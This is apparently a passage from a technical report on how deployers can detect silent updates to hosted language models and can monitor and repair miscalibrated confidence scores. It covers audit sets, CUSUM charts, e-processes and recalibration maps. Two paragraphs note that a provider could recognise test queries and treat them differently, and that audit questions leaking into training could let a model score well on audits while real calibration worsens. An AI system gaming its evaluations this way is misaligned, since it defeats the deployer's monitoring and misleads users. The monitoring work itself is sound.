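These tests check whether two sets of outputs have the same distribution, so they can flag harmless changes too. In December 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm about a model on the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test rejected one Mistral endpoint every time, mainly because the host left out the space at the start of each reply. After they put the space back, the rejection rate fell to 21%. Miao and colleagues found that minor changes to a model's settings could also make their test reject the same model, and the test can't distinguish those changes from a different model.

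Some endpoints keep changing. In November 2025, nearly every check of one Kimi model hosted by DeepInfra raised an alarm, while checks of the same model hosted by its developer, Moonshot, raised none. Repeated alarms are a reason to change hosts, because a deployer can't tie a recalibration map to a version that keeps shifting.

A test that detects no change does not prove that the model is the same, either. Tests of the first token miss changes that affect only later tokens, and they fail when the first token is hidden, as it was for two models on Amazon's cloud that reasoned before answering but did not show their reasoning. The letter "x" is also unlikely to trigger a filter for biology questions, so a hospital could get the same reply to "x" every hour while a stricter filter sent its real questions to a weaker model. Including some of the hospital's own prompts in the test would help,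 and model equality testing allows this.

A provider could also recognise test queries and treat them differently from ordinary ones. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would hurt a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Providers can also obstruct tests unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. The minimum would raise the annual cost of log probability tracking from $0.14 to at most about $1.70, which is still cheap.

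An alarm doesn't mean that the confidence scores are wrong, because the best tests can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may not noticeably affect calibration. The size of the difference is also a poor guide to the damage. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of the same models on programming problems, the MMD between versions explained only 39% of the variance in how far their accuracy differed, and the study didn't measure calibration.

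Border inputs can also miss a change that harms calibration. Suppose an update doubles every gap between logits, which makes a well-calibrated model overconfident without changing its top answers. Tied tokens would stay tied, so border inputs would not reveal the change. This is one of the rare exceptions to Chauvin and colleagues' theorem, and a real update would almost certainly disturb some of the ties as well. But lowering the temperature also multiplies every gap by a common factor, and Stability Monitor took 18 checks to detect that change. Log probability tracking should detect a doubling easily, since it would shift the log probabilities. A deployer that can get log probabilities therefore has a reason besides price to prefer them.

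An alarm also shows roughly when the model changed. Labelled cases from before then reflect the old model's performance, so the deployer should keep them separate from newer cases when checking the confidence scores.

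## How can an outsider tell that confidence has become miscalibrated?

When a label-free test raises an alarm, a deployer can send its audit set to the changed model and compare each answer and confidence score with the ones it stored from the old model. Unlike a hospital, it doesn't have to wait for new outcomes.

### Comparing answers one by one

For each question, let c be the model's confidence and let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with the subscripts 0 and 1 for the old and new versions. The change in overconfidence is the average over the audit set of

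d = (c₁ − c₀) − (y₁ − y₀)

If both versions give the same answer, the second bracket is zero and nobody has to grade that question again. This saves a lot of work on open-ended questions, where a person may have to judge whether a newly worded answer is still right.

Suppose the company with the bar at 0.90 has an audit set of 1,000 questions that resemble its daily traffic. After the update, confidence in 200 answers rises from 0.70 to 0.95, which raises mean confidence from 0.85 to 0.90. Thirty answers go from right to wrong and another 30 from wrong to right, so accuracy stays at 85% and overconfidence rises by 0.05. If the changes in confidence are unrelated to the changes in correctness, the standard error (the standard deviation of d divided by √1,000) is about 0.008, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the company had tested the two versions on separate sets of 1,000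 questions, the standard error would have been 0.015, and it would have needed more than three times as many questions for the same precision.

Served models are not fully repeatable, so the deployer should run the audit set at least twice on the old model to learn how much d normally varies. It should also keep its prompts and settings fixed. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found that choices such as prompt wording and model could shift the results of text-labelling tasks by 12 to 85 percentage points.

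Human grading is the main expense, and *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) shows how to do less of it. Each question scores +1 if only the new version gets it right, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The mean score, θ, is the change in accuracy. A second model estimates the probability of each score, and people grade randomly chosen questions until they can tell whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a chosen tolerance. The study covers only accuracy, but an estimate of θ can also be used to calculate the change in overconfidence, which is the mean change in confidence minus θ. Measuring the change in confidence needs no labels.

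If graders mainly check the questions on which the second model is unsure, they rarely grade its confident mistakes, so each one they do grade counts heavily. The test has to be conservative to allow for such a mistake, even if none appears. When Zhou and colleagues tried a standard method of this kind, it needed more labels as the second model's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%.

### Testing the intercept and slope

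The paired comparison measures what the update changed. It doesn't show whether the new confidence scores are valid, since the old ones may have been wrong too, and an average can hide high scores that are too high and low scores that are too low. To test validity, the deployer can fit the calibration regression to the new results and jointly test whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. The test statistic is twice the difference between the log likelihood with the fitted values and the log likelihood with 0 and 1. In a reasonably large sample from a calibrated model, it exceeds 5.99 5% of the time. For the company's 1,000 audit questions, it is about 61. Around 160 questions would be enough to detect the same miscalibration with 80% power.

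Schnellinger, Yang and colleagues tried this test on simulated data modelled on deaths after lung transplants. It tended to detect changes sooner than refitting the risk model and comparing its coefficients, which a deployer can't do with a provider's model. Neither method did well when the overall death rate and the effect of one predictor changed at the same time. An AI update could easily change several things at once, so a deployer should look at the reliability diagram as well as the test result.

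The older Hosmer–Lemeshow test groups predictions by confidence and compares expected with observed outcomes in each group, so its result depends on how the analyst draws the groups. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, applied it to predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan. For one set of predictions, different reasonable groupings gave p-values from 0 to 0.91, so an analyst could have chosen a grouping to get the conclusion they wanted.

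### What an audit set can miss

A deployer sends its audit questions to the provider every time it runs the audit. If those questions end up in training data, the next version may answer them correctly and confidently, and the audit results will look excellent even if calibration on customers' questions has gotten worse. Contract terms that forbid training on the deployer's data reduce this risk. The deployer can also hold back some of the questions and send them only after a serious alarm. A model that does much better on the questions from earlier audits than on the reserved ones was probably trained on the earlier questions.

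An audit set can also have a different mix of letters from real traffic. Suppose an update adds 0.02 to overconfidence on surgical letters and 0.11 on psychiatric letters. If 80% of a hospital's audit set is surgical and the rest is psychiatric, the audit shows a rise of 0.038. If 40% of its real letters are surgical, the true rise is 0.074. The hospital can correct this by weighting the result for each type by that type's share of current traffic, but weighting can't correct for a type of letter missing from the audit set.

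Averages also hide errors in small groups. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild drop in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even when a strong model checked 30% of the items, but separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same amount of checking. Separate monitors need stricter alarm thresholds because each one adds another chance of a false alarm, so it makes sense to choose in advance a few groups to monitor where errors would matter most.

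### Labels from live traffic

Only live traffic can show whether confidence is valid on the questions customers are asking now, but its labels (the right answers) often arrive late. If they took two weeks, about 920 extra wrong answers would reach customers before the company saw the first label from after the update.

The earliest labels can also mislead, because customers may complain about a wrong answer within hours but don't write in about a right one. The company should group answers by the day the model gave them, and judge each day's calibration only when most of that day's labels are in.

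Selective review causes a worse bias, because the company's staff label only answers that fall below the confidence threshold. If they also select the answers that look odd, the labeled answers are not a fair sample even of those below the threshold.

Checking a random 5% of the high-confidence answers fills the gap, provided the company weights them properly. After the update, staff would label all 200 answers below the bar, where overconfidence is −0.03, and 40 of the 800 above it, where overconfidence is 0.07. A plain average over the 240 labels is −0.013, so the model looks slightly underconfident. But each of the 40 stands for 20 answers. In general, the estimate is

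overconfidence = (1/N) · Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)/πᵢ

where N is the number of answers that day, the sum runs over the labelled ones, and πᵢ is the probability that staff would check answer i. With π = 1 below the bar and 0.05 above it, the estimate is (−6 + 56)/1,000 = 0.05, which is correct. The extra 40 checks are affordable, since the update has also cut the review queue by 200. Reviewers should grade without seeing the model's confidence, which could sway them.

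A second model can supplement a small number of human labels. Suppose it grades all 800 unreviewed answers and marks 93% of them right. In the random sample of 40, it marks two more answers right than the human reviewers do, which is 5% of the sample. The corrected estimate is 93% − 5% = 88%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) used this idea to monitor a small question-answering model and shortened the average time to an alarm.

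According to research that Zhou and colleagues summarise, such a correction reduces the number of labels needed by at most half if the grading model is no more accurate than the model it grades. The grader's provider can also silently update the grader. Li therefore has the grader regularly rescore a fixed set of human-scored items. If its scores on those items change, the grader has changed, whether or not the product has.

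### How many labels does it take?

Take only the company's high-confidence answers, which have a mean confidence of 0.95. To test whether the share right still matches, the company compares its sample with a known number, 0.95, and needs no labels from before the update. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the normal approximation gives

n = [1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

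where p₀ is 0.95 and p₁ is the true share right after the update. For p₁ = 0.88, n is about 100. Smaller falls take far more labels.

| True share right | Labels needed | Days at 40 labels a day |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 100 | 3 |
| 90% | 185 | 5 |
| 92% | 480 | 12 |
| 94% | 3,900 | 98 |

The approximation is slightly optimistic, because a calibrated model would make only about five errors in 100 answers. An exact test on 100 labels would raise an alarm at 11 or more errors and detect the fall to 88% about 67% of the time. The labels must also be a random sample of the high-confidence answers, so even a thousand labels from the review queue would not help.

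### Why daily testing misleads

If nothing is wrong and the company runs a test at the 5% significance level on fresh data every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

Reusing old data makes the daily tests less independent but doesn't prevent frequent false alarms. Li tested the common practice of rerunning a test at the 5% significance level on a moving window of recent results whenever a new result arrives. It raised false alarms in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed, and in 67% in a second set of experiments on summaries.

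The company could divide the 5% among 30 planned tests, so that each has a false-alarm rate of 0.17%. Each day's test would then need about 190 labels instead of 100 to detect the fall to 88%, and the company would have to stop or start again after 30 days. Testing just once at the end can miss errors that cancel out. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who waits a year to check a new model, by which time errors in the first six months may have been cancelled out by opposite errors in the next six. A provider that releases an update and later reverses it could produce the same pattern.

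### CUSUM charts

Factories have long used cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts to detect small, lasting changes in a production process. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) adapts these charts to track calibration. The adapted chart needs only the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, so a deployer can use it without access to the model.

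The deployer first chooses the smallest miscalibration worth catching quickly, such as a halving of the odds that an answer is right. A confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, and halving them gives 9.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.905. Each label then adds a score W, the logarithm of how much more likely the outcome is under the halved odds than under the stated confidence:

- A right answer adds ln(0.905/0.95) = −0.049.
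- A wrong answer adds ln(0.095/0.05) = 0.644, so one wrong answer outweighs 13 right ones.

The running total is

S_new = max(0, S_old + W)

and an alarm goes off when S passes a control limit. While the company's model is calibrated, W averages −0.014 per label, which keeps S near zero. After the update it averages 0.034, so with 40 labels a day S climbs by about 1.4 a day. If the limit were 4, the alarm would come after roughly three days.

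Because S can't fall below zero, months of good results don't delay the alarm. Franck and colleagues recommend adjusting the alarm limit for S to the day's confidence scores. At each step they simulate 5,000 sets of outcomes as if the model were calibrated, then set the limit so that S would have a fixed, small probability of passing it by chance.

With that probability at 0.5%, their simulated charts ran for an average of 205 to 234 steps before a false alarm. When the true odds were double or half the stated ones, or the log odds were doubled or halved, the charts took 14 to 43 steps to raise an alarm. Each step had between one and four labels on average. The company's results would differ because these simulations used probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, while most of the company's scores are near the top, where errors are rare.

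A CUSUM chart designed to detect halved odds won't quickly detect doubled odds, so the researchers suggest separate charts for upward shifts, downward shifts, scores that are too extreme, and scores that are not extreme enough. An update can move confidence in any of these directions, so a deployer probably needs all four. Every CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm, but the deployer can choose how often, and should set stricter limits to allow for the extra false alarms from running four charts.

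### Calibration curves that follow the data

Davis, in *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, took a different approach for hospitals. Instead of looking for one chosen kind of shift, her system keeps an up-to-date calibration curve and watches how far it moves from the ideal. A simplified version with the two-number curve from earlier works like this:

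1. Start with a = 0 and b = 1. For a new answer with confidence c, compute the curve's current estimate q, where logit(q) = a + b · logit(c).
2. When the label y arrives, nudge the curve towards it: add η(y − q) to a, and η(y − q) · logit(c) to b. The step size η is a small number such as 0.01.
3. Record the gap between c and the updated curve at c.
4. Keep a window of recent gaps and try splitting it into an older and a newer part at every possible point. If the newer part has a clearly higher average at any split, raise an alarm and drop the older part.

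A wrong answer given with 95% confidence moves a from 0 to −0.0095 and b from 1 to 0.972. A right answer at the same confidence moves them only to 0.0005 and 1.0015. After many labels, the curve settles near the model's current calibration.

The last step uses adaptive windowing (ADWIN), a general method for detecting changes in a stream of data. According to the documentation for CapyMOA, a software library for data streams, ADWIN signals a change when the averages of two parts of its window differ by more than a statistical bound. The window size does not have to be fixed in advance. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) describes the trade-off between small windows, which react quickly, and large ones, which are more stable.

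In simulations and hospital case studies, the system detected calibration drift accurately. In the simulations, most of the cases left in the window after an alarm came from after the drift began, which makes them useful for fitting a correction. Davis designed the method for any model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, although Franck and colleagues describe it as limited to logistic regression models. Whether a language model's answer is right is also a yes-or-no outcome.

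The hospital evidence doesn't show how well the method handles a sudden update. The curve moves in small steps, so it takes time to catch up after an abrupt change, and a larger step size makes it noisier. If a label-free alarm shows roughly when the model changed, a deployer can start a new window at that date instead of searching for a split.

### Tests that allow constant checking

Some tests keep their error rate however often the deployer looks and whenever it decides to stop. They work like a series of bets against the claim that the model is calibrated. Henzi and colleagues give the payoff for a single answer. The deployer starts with $1 and, before seeing the label, picks its own probability q that the answer is right. It then multiplies its money by

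q/c if the answer is right, and (1 − q)/(1 − c) if it is wrong.

If the model is calibrated, the answer is right with probability c, so the expected multiplier is

c · q/c + (1 − c) · (1 − q)/(1 − c) = 1

and no choice of q can make money on average. A large fortune is therefore evidence of miscalibration. The fortune is an example of an e-process, which is a running measure of evidence that never goes below zero and whose expected value, if the hypothesis is true, is at most 1 at any time the analyst might choose to stop.

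Ville's inequality (1939) then limits false alarms. If the model is calibrated, the chance that the fortune ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, the deployer raises an alarm when the fortune reaches $20. This limit holds for the whole monitoring period, even if the deployer checks after every label and continues indefinitely.

Suppose the company bets on q = 0.88 whenever the model gives a confidence of 0.95. Each right answer multiplies the money by 0.926, and each wrong one multiplies it by 2.4. After the update, the money takes 80 to 90 labels on average to reach $20, about as many as the single planned test needed. But the company wouldn't know the right q in advance, and betting on 0.75 would tend to lose money even though the model has become overconfident. Henzi and colleagues therefore estimate q from earlier labels. The company can also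 split its dollar among several bets, because the average of several e-processes is also an e-process.

The deployer should cap confidence scores of exactly 100% at 99%, as with the calibration regression, because one wrong answer at 100% would make the fortune infinite.

In long-running monitoring, this test can become very slow to detect an update because the company's bet on 0.88 steadily loses money beforehand. After 1,000 labels from a calibrated model, or 25 days at 40 a day, less than a trillionth of a dollar would be left, and the company would then need about 850 labels from the updated model to reach $20. Bets that adapt to recent results lose less. The simplest remedy is to start with a new dollar whenever a label-free test raises an alarm, although each restart adds another 5% chance of a false alarm. A CUSUM chart suits monitoring between such alarms better because it doesn't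 accumulate losses.

Late labels can also break the guarantee. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that the simple running product is generally no longer valid when a forecaster must issue new forecasts before learning the outcomes of earlier ones. One repair dampens the process so severely that the test loses much of its power. Late labels are probably less of a problem for unrelated customer questions than for inflation, where one month's outcome is closely tied to the next.

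Li's experiment is the closest thing to a trial on an AI update. An e-process tracked the gap between a model's scores and human scores on a fixed set of items, and it detected the switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. A Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of the CUSUM chart, stayed within its false-alarm limit but detected the switch only 8% of the time. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one way of tuning the Page–Hinkley detector. The experiment also tested for a shift in the model's average scores, which were quality ratings rather than probabilities of being right.

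### Setting the alarm by cost

With enough labels, any of these tests will detect miscalibration too small to matter, so some developers set a threshold on its size. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a COVID-19 model that its developers checked after every 500 patients, using data from the latest 2,000. They updated it when the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 0.03. This is better than relying on a p-value, but a gap that is harmless in one place can cause harm in another.

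Suppose a review costs the company $2 and always catches an error, and a wrong answer that reaches a customer costs $20. Skipping the review saves money if the answer's chance of being wrong is below 2/20, or 10%, which is why the bar is 0.90. If the high-confidence answers fall from 95% right to 92%, the extra errors cost the company money, but reviewing all of those answers would still cost more. At 88%, the expected loss per unreviewed answer is $2.40, so reviewing them all would be cheaper. The decision therefore depends on whether the share right has fallen below 90%, not on whether it still equals 95%.

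Proving that takes a lot of data. A one-sided 5% test would need about 1,500 labels to distinguish 88% from 90% with 80% power, or more than five weeks at 40 a day. But the company doesn't need proof before it acts. Consider the 800 unreviewed answers in a day:

| True share right | Cost of errors without review | Cost of reviewing all | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $800 | $1,600 | Don't review, saving $800 |
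| 88% | $1,920 | $1,600 | Review, saving $320 |

If these are the only two possibilities, reviewing everything pays off once the probability of the bad case exceeds 800/(800 + 320), or 71%. A 5% test requires much stronger evidence than that. If a wrong answer cost $100 instead, the company should have been reviewing these answers even before the update.

Some errors can't sensibly be priced. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) adds up the costs of running a model, retrying, reviewing and making errors that can be priced, but treats harms such as a severe clinical mistake as hard limits that no saving can offset. A hospital that follows this approach would base its alarm threshold on the highest rate of severe errors it can tolerate. Finding no severe errors in a sample would give it limited reassurance, because if the true rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding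 none in 300 randomly chosen answers.

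## How can miscalibrated confidence be repaired?

A deployer that finds its confidence scores miscalibrated has to decide how much to change. Clinical statisticians face the same choice with outdated risk models, and they order the possible updates by how many parameters must be estimated from new data. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) covers four options, which are leaving the model alone, correcting its intercept, correcting both its intercept and slope, and refitting every weight. For AI confidence scores, it makes sense to add a flexible map, such as isotonic regression, and switching to a different model.

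| Update | What changes | Numbers to estimate | Can a deployer do it without the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the scores alone | Nothing | 0 | Yes |
| Correct the intercept | All log odds move by the same amount | 1 | Yes |
| Correct intercept and slope | The log odds also stretch or shrink | 2 | Yes |
| Fit a flexible map | The curve can take almost any rising shape | Grows with the data | Yes, with enough labels |
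| Refit the model | Every weight | One per weight | No |
| Replace the model | Everything | None, if the new model is ready-made | Only by switching to another model |

Every update up to and including the flexible map adjusts only the score, so a deployer needs only stored scores and labels. Refitting a clinical equation means re-estimating perhaps a dozen weights, but a language model has billions, and the provider controls them. On a smaller scale, a deployer can fit its own regression that predicts whether an answer is right from several signals, such as the stated percentage, the agreement among repeated answers and the type of question. This regression can change how answers rank by confidence, so it could improve discrimination as well as calibration. But it needs more labels than a two-number correction, and the next silent update can make it just as outdated.

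According to *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, simple updates are often enough when the new data differ little from the data used to build the model, but larger differences may require revising its weights. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats an older rule that researchers should measure a model's performance on new data before updating it.

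That rule also helps prevent a map from hiding a fault that somebody should fix. Suppose a software change cuts off the second page of every discharge letter. The model gets more billing codes wrong, and a new map lowers its confidence to match. The scores are calibrated again, but the hospital should have restored the missing pages.

### Repairing the company's scores

Correcting the intercept multiplies every answer's odds of being right by the same factor. For the company with a bar at 0.90, the intercept that restores the average is about −0.53, so the factor is e^(−0.53), or 0.59. Correcting the slope as well gives the map

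logit(q) = 0.59 + 0.48 · logit(c)

where c is the raw confidence and q the corrected one.

| | Raw confidence | Intercept corrected | Intercept and slope corrected | True share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 answers | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 200 answers | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| All answers | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The intercept correction makes the average confidence exactly right, but the confidence for each group is wrong. Because 0.92 is still above the threshold, the same 800 answers go to customers unread, and 96 of them are still wrong. A company that monitored only average confidence would think it had solved the problem.

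The two-number map fits both groups because a straight line can pass through any two points. Setting q to 0.90 and solving for c gives a new raw cut-off of about 0.967. In this simplified example every high score is exactly 0.95, so all 800 answers now go to reviewers. Real scores would be spread out, and answers above 0.967 could still skip review.

That cut-off lies above both points, so it depends on the line staying straight where there are no data. Even if it does, 1,000 audit labels give a 95% interval for the cut-off of roughly 0.94 to 0.98. Staff should therefore keep checking a random sample of the answers that pass.

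The repair also can't restore lost discrimination, however good its estimates are. At $2 per review and $20 per error that reaches a customer, the company's daily cost was $1,400 before the update and $2,320 after it. The intercept correction saves nothing. The two-number map lowers the cost to $2,000 by sending all 1,000 answers to review, which costs less than reviewing only some and letting 96 errors through. That is still $600 a day more than before the update, because of the lost discrimination.

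### Choosing the simplest adequate update

A more flexible update nearly always fits the labels at hand better, even if it will do worse on new cases. A deployer could test each update separately against the raw scores, but several tests give several chances of a false alarm. Vergouwe and colleagues avoid this with a closed testing procedure, which runs likelihood ratio tests in a fixed order:

1. Compare the fully refitted model with the original. If refitting doesn't fit significantly better, keep the original.
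2. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with the intercept correction. If refitting isn't significantly better, correct only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with the correction of intercept and slope. If refitting isn't significantly better, use that correction. If it is, use the refitted model.

If the original model needs no correction, an analyst changes it only when the first test gives a false alarm. In simulations this happened 5% to 8% of the time, compared with an intended 5%, and the rates were highest in the smallest samples.

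The procedure worked well for a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. Its developers had used hospital patients, 20% of whom had indolent cancer, but the share was 49% among 278 men from a screening programme. For these men, the model's slope was almost perfect at 1.01, but its intercept was off by 2.58. Refitting the model improved significantly on the original but not on correcting the intercept alone (p = 0.40), so the procedure selected the intercept correction. This was sensible because the refitted model was overfitted, with an estimated slope of 0.86 on new patients.

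The procedure can give a different result when there is more data or the model's errors are different. It selected a full refit for a model predicting death after brain injury, tested on 822 patients, and for a model predicting serious infection in 2,019 feverish children. In both cases refitting raised the AUROC by only about 0.01, so a statistically significant improvement may be too small to matter.

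A deployer has no refitted language model to compare against, so it can use the richest map it is willing to fit instead. Suppose the company uses the two-number map. With 1,000 audit labels, the test statistic is about 61 against the raw scores, above the significance threshold of 5.99. The statistic is about 33 against the intercept correction, above the threshold of 3.84. Under this procedure, the company therefore corrects both numbers.

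If the company had only 100 labels, in the same proportions, the statistics would be about 6.1 and 3.3. The procedure would then stop at the intercept correction, which would fix none of the 96 errors. Because a small sample can make an inadequate repair look adequate, the company should also check whether the repairs it is considering lead to different decisions. They do in this case, so it should get more labels before relying on the intercept correction.

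*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends the procedure to outcomes with more than two categories, which would suit a deployer that grades answers as right, partly right or wrong. But likelihood ratio tests depend on counting the parameters of regression models, which doesn't work well for random forests or isotonic maps.

Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, developed a test for any model of a yes-or-no outcome. It weighs the accuracy of each candidate update against its simplicity, allows for the uncertainty of small samples, and aims to recommend a simple update that gives up no performance. On simulated data its choices mostly matched the cause of the problem:

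| What changed in the simulation | What the test generally recommended |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No update |
| The mix of patients | No update, or a modest recalibration |
| How common the outcome was | Correct the intercept |
| How predictors relate to the outcome | Refit |

On small samples of real hospital admissions, the test sometimes selected a simpler update than later results justified. The company's 100 labels would cause the same problem.

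A deployer can apply the same principle to its own maps. It splits the labels into five parts, fits each map on four of them, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been used for scoring. It then uses the simplest map whose Brier score is about as good as the best. Testing on separate labels is essential. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, fitted isotonic maps to the confidence of Laya, a small open model that chooses among options the user supplies. The calibration error was 0.000 on the labels used to fit the maps and 0.108 on labels held back.

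### Trials of updating strategies

Davis's thesis combined her system for detecting drift, which determines when to act, with the update-choosing test, which determines how much to change. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a later trial of this kind of surveillance, using the same test, at US veterans' hospitals. The model predicted kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart. The trial used past records of 90,295 procedures from the six years after the model was developed.

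Average calibration was measured by the ratio of observed to expected injuries, which is 1 when the average prediction is right. Without updates the ratio was 0.75, so the model predicted a third too many injuries. Retraining it every year, five times in all, brought the ratio to 0.94. Surveillance brought it to 1.01 with one retraining and two recalibrations, which are smaller updates.

The trial changed both the timing and the type of update, so it can't show which helped. The ratio also measures only average calibration, and the company's intercept correction would have scored a perfect 1. But average calibration still mattered for the veterans' hospitals, which used the predictions to compare regions. The outdated model made most of the 18 regions look better than expected. After either type of update, 16 performed as expected and two were getting worse.

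A test does not always work better than a fixed rule. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) took a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant and updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015, using only that quarter's patients. They then tested each updated model on the next quarter's patients.

| Strategy | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
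|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Always correct the intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Always correct intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Closed testing procedure | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Always refit | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

Refitting did badly because it estimated 15 numbers from about 60 deaths a quarter. The closed testing procedure changed the model in 12 of the 24 quarters, and five of those changes were full refits, which probably explains its poor slope. When it updated every two quarters with twice the data, it performed almost as well as the simple corrections. Deployers can't refit a provider's model, but they could make the same mistake by fitting a regression on many signals of their own.

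*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) also shows the danger of refitting on scarce labels. Ma, Jia and Zhang built a screening score for suicide attempts among US school students from 2015 survey answers and applied it to four later surveys. The score ranked students about as well as before, with AUROCs of 0.852 to 0.860, but overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys. When they used 250 new labels to update the score, correcting the intercept gave a better Brier score and AUROC than refitting did, in all 50 repetitions for every survey.

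Calibration counted as close if the intercept was within 0.10 of zero and the slope was between 0.90 and 1.10. With 1,000 labels, the intercept correction met this standard in 76% to 88% of repetitions, compared with 66% to 84% for correcting both intercept and slope and 22% to 70% for refitting. In 2021 the original score was already closely calibrated, and updating it only added random error.

This is strong evidence against refitting with few labels, but weaker evidence that deployers should adjust only the intercept. The score's slope stayed between 0.99 and 1.01 throughout, so only the intercept needed repair. But the company's slope fell to 0.48. An AI update can change the spread of confidence as easily as its average, so a deployer should normally estimate both the intercept and the slope, and adjust the intercept alone only if the slope is clearly close to 1.

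The number of labels can also be misleading, because having few cases of the rarer outcome limits how much a sample can show. The 250 students included only 19 to 27 who had attempted suicide. For high-confidence answers, the rarer outcome is an error, so if 95% of the answers are right, 250 labels contain only about 12 errors.

Refitting a model is unsafe, even with more data, if doctors have acted on its warnings, because their actions change the records used to retrain it. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* reports an analysis of 130,000 intensive-care admissions by Akhil Vaid and colleagues. After one retraining, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) at a threshold that still caught 90% of deaths.

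### One correction or several

Using a single calibration map for all questions can make calibration worse if different kinds of question need opposite corrections. Khan and Misri tested Laya on 1,065 synthetic questions. Its confidence was 22 points too high on questions with 12 options and 5 points too low on those with three to five. These errors partly cancelled, so the overall expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.073.

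Using one temperature for all the questions raised the overall ECE to 0.173, because it flattened scores that were already too low. A separate temperature for each kind of question cut the ECE to 0.039. The researchers didn't need access to Laya's weights, because raising each reported probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 has the same effect as dividing the logits by T.

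Separate maps need labels for every group. Khan and Misri averaged the ECE over the groups and counted how many labels each method needed to cut that average by more than about a third:

| Method | Labels needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 10 |
| Platt scaling (intercept and slope) | 20 |
| Histogram (each score becomes the share right in its bin) | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 |

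With 320 labels per group, Platt scaling was the most accurate. A deployer would probably see worse results than these, because a language model wrote and labelled the questions, and the fitting and test questions came from the same generator. Separate temperatures helped 21 of 33 model versions when the researchers tested on a question set they had left out of the fitting, compared with 31 when they split the questions at random.

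A deployer may not need a calibration map if it only wants to decide which answers to review. With a single cut-off on Laya's raw confidence, meant to allow 10% errors, only 6.9% of answers passed without review. Using a separate temperature for each group raised this to 46.3%. Separate cut-offs on the raw confidence reached 45.4% with a similar error rate, so most of the gain came from treating the groups separately.

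Separate conformal thresholds also work better. In the experiments on repeated fine-tuning, Shihab and colleagues compared several repairs on the task sequence where Llama-3 8B had lost the most coverage.

| Repair | Coverage lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | 33.1 |
| One new threshold from the latest task | 12.8 |
| A new temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| One new threshold from all tasks pooled | 5.6 |
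| A new threshold for each task, from 200 labelled cases | 1.8 |

A pooled threshold did worse than separate ones because it guarantees coverage only for the mixture of tasks, not for each task.

With separate thresholds, the remaining loss was 4.8 points with 50 labelled cases per task, 1.8 with 200 and 0.6 with 1,000. In theory, a conformal threshold reaches 90% coverage on average with any number of cases, but coverage varies from one threshold to another, with a standard deviation of about 4 points for 50 cases and about 2 for 200. A deployer that can label 200 cases for each important task would therefore usually get close to 90%, provided the cases resemble its current questions and it knows which task each new question belongs to. The table comes from one model and one sequence of tasks, but separate thresholds set with 200 cases worked similarly across all five models.

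### When recalibration can't help

All these repairs assume that the scores still contain useful information. Zhang and Yang studied what happens when they may not, using AI judges, which are models that grade other work. Their judges scored proposals for machine-learning research, based on real conference submissions whose weaknesses human reviewers had identified. A simplified formula for the score is

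score = g(w · z + b)

where z contains the judge's assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty, w their weights, b an offset, and g the conversion of the total into a reported score. A new version can change each part, and each change needs a different response:

- **The origin moves.** A change in b makes all the scores harsher or more lenient but preserves their order. Recalibration can correct this.
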